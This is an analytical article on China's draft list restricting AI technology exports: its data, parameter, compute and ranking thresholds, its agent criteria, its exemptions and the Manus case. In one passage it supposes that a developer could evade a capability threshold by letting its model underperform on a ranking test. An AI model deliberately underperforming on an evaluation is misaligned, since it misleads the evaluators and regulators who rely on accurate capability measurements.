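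These definitions are broad, so officials draw up more specific lists. In Shanghai, regulators for each industry have companies grade their data and then compile catalogues of important data, under the Shanghai Municipal Government's *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境负面清单管理办法（试行）*. The Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) gives examples from the car industry, including street images taken near military sites and government offices, traffic flows that reflect economic activity, and data on how a region's charging network operates.

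Suppose a Chinese carmaker trains a model on such street images to help cars recognise their surroundings. If officials count it as a large model, the carmaker would need a licence to give the weights to a German partner. According to 玉渊谭天, the data tests apply regardless of how many parameters a model has. The concern is presumably that someone could recover the images from the weights, or use the model to learn what they showed.

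The draft makes an exception for traces of important data, up to 0.1% of the training data. The proposed biosecurity data levels leave open how much restricted data it takes to restrict a whole model, but this threshold settles it for important data. If officials measure the share in tokens, though, a developer training on 15.5 trillion tokens, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2, could include 15.5 billion tokens of important data. A developer could also get below the limit by adding more public text, which would not remove any secrets the model had memorised. An absolute limit would prevent this, but even a few pages can contain something damaging.

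华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) quotes the prohibited entry, which covers large models that provide services after training on China's core data. A laboratory could argue that a model it used only for internal research provided no service. Officials would probably reject that argument if the laboratory tried to export the weights, but the final text could settle the point by dropping the reference to services.

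### Three thresholds for large models

The remaining tests concern ability and size. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world when exported.

The first figure is the one the United States used in its 2025 rule. Kimi K3 is well below it. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would reach 10^26 operations only after

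10^26 / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion tokens

of pretraining, about ten times as many as Moonshot used for Kimi K2. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, but it would have to be enormous to close that gap. Kimi K3 still meets the second condition easily, with 2.8 trillion parameters in all.

In the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 荣 (2026) applies the conditions to four leading Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* puts Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion parameters.

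| Model | Parameters | Condition it meets | Weights | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 2.8 trillion | Parameter count | Published | Published weights stay free |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | Over 2 trillion | Parameter count | Open version published | Published weights stay free |
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | Over 2 trillion | Parameter count | Closed | Licence needed to export them |
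| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | Published | Published weights stay free |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has too few parameters for the second condition but meets the third, because 荣 places it in the global top ten. If it dropped to eleventh, DeepSeek could export even an unpublished version without a licence, provided its training compute and data didn't require one. ERNIE 5.0 would still need a licence however far it fell in the rankings.

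So of the four models, the draft would restrict the weights only of ERNIE 5.0, the one that nobody outside Baidu can download.

### What a parameter count measures

A parameter count is easy to verify. The developer chooses it before training starts, and an official with the file can count the numbers in it. The official would need records from the developer's data centre to verify training compute. The parameter count also stays the same if a company stores the weights in fewer bits to make the file smaller.

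But parameter count is a weak indicator of ability, especially for mixture-of-experts models, where most parameters are idle at any moment. A briefly trained model with 2.1 trillion parameters would need a licence, while one with 1.9 trillion that was trained for much longer and was better at everything might not.

A fixed parameter threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Kimi K3 has 896 experts. If they hold nearly all of its 2.8 trillion parameters, each has about 3 billion, and removing about 260 would bring the model below 2 trillion. That would make the model worse overall, but perhaps not for a particular foreign customer whose work rarely activates some of the experts. Moonshot has no reason to do this with K3, which it has already published, but Baidu might if it wanted to sell a copy of ERNIE 5.0 abroad without applying for a licence.

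Developers can also use distillation to get around the parameter count, and the ranking condition may be intended to cover distilled models. It applies to unusually capable models of any size, however they were trained.

### Ranking as a criterion

A ranking has an advantage over any fixed number because nobody has to amend it as models improve. The ten best models of 2028 will be much better than those of 2026, and the condition will apply to them without a new announcement. A ranking also limits how many models officials have to examine, since only ten can meet the condition at any time, while a compute threshold can come to cover hundreds of ordinary models.

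Whether a company needs a licence then depends on which ranking officials use, and neither 荣 nor 玉渊谭天 identifies one. A model's rank varies with the test, so a model near tenth place could easily need a licence under one ranking and not under another.

Officials would also have to decide what counts as one model. Companies often sell several versions of a model, including some that reason longer before answering. If a ranking lists every version separately, three American companies could fill the top ten, and no Chinese model would meet the condition. If it lists only each company's best model, several Chinese developers would probably qualify.

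A model's rank can also fall when competitors release better models. Suppose a Chinese model is in eighth place when its developer agrees to install a copy in a data centre in Jakarta. A month later, three American companies release better models, and the Chinese model drops to eleventh. It is as capable and as dangerous as before, but its developer can now send the weights without a licence if they meet neither of the other two conditions. 荣 notes that the big American companies have released new models in quick succession since the autumn, so a developer might not have to wait long.

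The reverse can also happen. While Anthropic's two models were withdrawn in June, a ranking of only the available models would have moved every Chinese model below them up two places. A company in eleventh or twelfth place would then have needed a licence because of a decision in Washington.

A developer that wants to export freely could also influence its rank by not submitting its model to the testing company, or by letting it underperform on the test. Wanting a high score for advertising discourages most companies from doing this, but a company that sells mainly to a few foreign governments may not care about public rankings.

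Whether a ranking makes sense depends on what the list is for. If China wants to keep its best technology from competitors, a global ranking is a reasonable measure, because a foreign company has less to gain from the eleventh-best model. If it wants to prevent misuse, officials would do better to compare a model with those that anyone can download, as the EU's Code of Practice does, and to base the comparison on hacking or biology skills rather than general performance.

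### Agents for defence and critical infrastructure

An AI agent combines a model with software that lets it plan and carry out a task over many steps. The draft would restrict agents that meet any one of three sets of thresholds, which 荣 lists:

| Ability | What an agent must manage |
|---|---|
| Planning | Divide work into at least 20 subtasks with 80% accuracy, and complete 90% of the subtasks |
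| Teamwork | Coordinate at least 60 agents at once, in no more than twice the time one agent needs, with 85% agreement |
| Using tools | Choose among at least 200 outside tools with 90% accuracy, and succeed 90% of the time when combining three or more |

The planning threshold is lower than it looks. If an agent has to complete 20 subtasks in a row, each with an independent 90% chance of success, it finishes the whole job with a probability of

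0.9^20 ≈ 12%.

An agent that fails seven jobs out of eight could therefore meet the threshold. Real agents can notice a mistake and try again, so they would usually do better. Many commercial agents probably already qualify. 荣 expects the list to affect the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai if these companies transfer them abroad or install them on foreign servers.

The restricted category also covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions. To qualify, an agent must respond within 200 milliseconds while controlling at least ten units, beat more than 90% of human players in standard games, and either plan at least 20 steps ahead or coordinate at least ten agents. These conditions suggest military uses such as controlling a group of drones, but they also fit software that plays *StarCraft II* or *Honor of Kings*. The games themselves could still be exported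 freely, but 荣 thinks officials would examine the decision-making software behind them.

End use then determines whether an agent is restricted or prohibited. A company could apply for a licence to export an agent that manages a factory's orders. It could not export an equally capable agent that it had built specially or mainly for national critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

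American officials usually ask what a foreign buyer will do with a technology, while the Chinese test mostly concerns what the developer built the agent to do. This makes sense if the worry is that an agent built to run China's power grid would reveal how the grid works and where it is weak. It also avoids relying on the buyer's promises. But the words "specially or mainly" are open to interpretation. If a company sold the same general agent to offices and to the army, and put everything specific to the army in a separate component, only that component would clearly be prohibited.

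### What companies can still do abroad

The ministry's spokesperson explained the exemptions in MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published with the announcement. They determine most of the list's practical effect.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Use of technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Not controlled |
| New open-source release of restricted technology | Near-automatic licence |
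| Running a restricted model on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Access through an app, website or programming interface | Not an export |
| A lightweight version on a user's own device | Not an export |

The ministry says exports in the near-automatic cases can basically go ahead as soon as the company reports them. The same treatment covers joint research with foreign resources and work on international standards. A model trained on core data presumably could not use this route, because companies cannot apply for a licence to export prohibited technology.

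*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that Chinese officials want oversight when a company transfers a model or installs it on servers abroad. A foreign company could still pay for online access to ERNIE 5.0 and distil it. By contrast, in June the US Commerce Department required a licence even for foreigners who only used Anthropic's service.

The exemption for public technology covers only what a developer has published. Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3, but it would still need a licence to export an unreleased improved version or unpublished training methods if they met the thresholds. A foreign partner that wanted Moonshot's help training its own model might therefore face more obstacles than one that downloaded Kimi K3.

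These rules are stricter about giving weights to one foreign company than about publishing them, which is odd if the concern is misuse. Baidu would need an ordinary licence to give the weights of ERNIE 5.0 to a single Malaysian bank, which could promise to guard them, but it would get a licence almost automatically to publish the same weights, and nobody could recall them afterwards.

The result is easier to understand as industrial policy. According to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, four of the five best open-weight models are Chinese. BOFIT explains that Chinese developers publish weights to gain market share and then earn money from cloud and support services. A private transfer brings none of these benefits to the wider industry and may strengthen a particular competitor.

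### Manus and the sale of companies

The list would probably restrain the sale of Chinese AI companies more than the spread of their published models. The case that most concerned officials seems to have been Manus, a start-up whose AI agent attracted a great deal of attention in the spring of 2025. 荣 describes what followed:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Manus moves its headquarters and core staff to Singapore |
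| December 2025 | Meta announces that it will buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion |
| Within two weeks | Several Chinese ministries begin an investigation |
| April 2026 | China's foreign investment review office prohibits the purchase and orders the parties to undo it |
| August 2026 | Manus announces that the deal is over and that it is independent again |

A research institute at Fudan University called this kind of move "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning that a company washes off its Chinese origins before a foreign buyer arrives.

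China stopped Meta's purchase of Manus with its existing power to review foreign investment, without needing the new list. The list would let officials act earlier. If Manus had owned listed technology in 2025, it would have had to register or apply for a licence before transferring that technology to Singapore, months before Meta made an offer. Companies must already register when a foreign owner takes control of their technology, which covers a purchase like Meta's even if no file crosses a border. Rules on outbound investment that took effect in July 2026 also cover companies' moves abroad.

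A licence requirement can delay the transfer of code and weights, but it has less effect on what engineers know. An engineer who remembers how an agent works can help build another. Manus's core staff moved to Singapore, and much of the company's value presumably moved with them.

OODAloop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials talked with Chinese companies in July about limiting foreign downloads. Those limits would have gone further, though foreign customers would have kept access to the services. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that concern about American models such as Mythos had increased the pressure to protect Chinese ones.

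The October draft is much less strict about publication. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told 玉渊谭天 that the ministries had kept adjusting the technical criteria since the first version as the industry changed, and had accepted many of the companies' suggestions. The companies now want clearer instructions on how to comply.

### The ministry's reasons and its critics

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that the ministry presents the revision as routine and says it does not target any country. The ministry argues that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI that writes malicious code to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems. Officials also promise to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced.

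The draft's treatment of open-source releases weakens this explanation, although hacking is a real danger. GLM-5.3, which can write working attacks on the Firefox browser, became available to everyone at about the time the ministries proposed to ban exports of malicious-code technology. The spokesperson did not say whether the ban would cover a general model that can write such code. If it does, it could block exports of many of the best Chinese models. If it covers only specialised tools, an attacker can download a general model instead.

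玉渊谭天 defends openness on safety grounds. It points out that testing a model costs far less than training one, so when developers publish their weights, many more researchers can look for problems and build protections. But those researchers may find a danger only when it is too late to recall the weights. The argument would be stronger if China required a test for dangerous abilities before granting the near-automatic licence.

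The same account argues that the numerical thresholds show companies where the limits are and let officials concentrate on the exports that matter. It contrasts the draft with the American rule of 2025, which treated countries differently. This is a fair point in the draft's favour, and a developer would certainly find the draft easier to follow than the classified US test. But the draft is not entirely neutral between countries. The ministry promises more help with exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization for purposes such as building AI capacity. Officials also decide each ordinary licence, so they may apply the list more strictly to some buyers than to others.

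Outside analysts mostly expect the draft to affect companies that expand abroad. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) expects these companies to face more clearly defined restrictions. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warns that foreign companies could lose access to important technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to China's competition with Washington.

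In July, before the draft appeared, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* asked whether Beijing would license, lock down or freely release a Chinese model as capable as Claude Mythos. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang had predicted that such a model would appear before the end of 2026. Under the draft, its developer could publish it with a near-automatic licence, unless core data or the ban on malicious-code technology prevented this. Officials may be more cautious about approving a particular model that can also break into Chinese networks. They could stop its release without changing any threshold by ending automatic approval for open-source releases.
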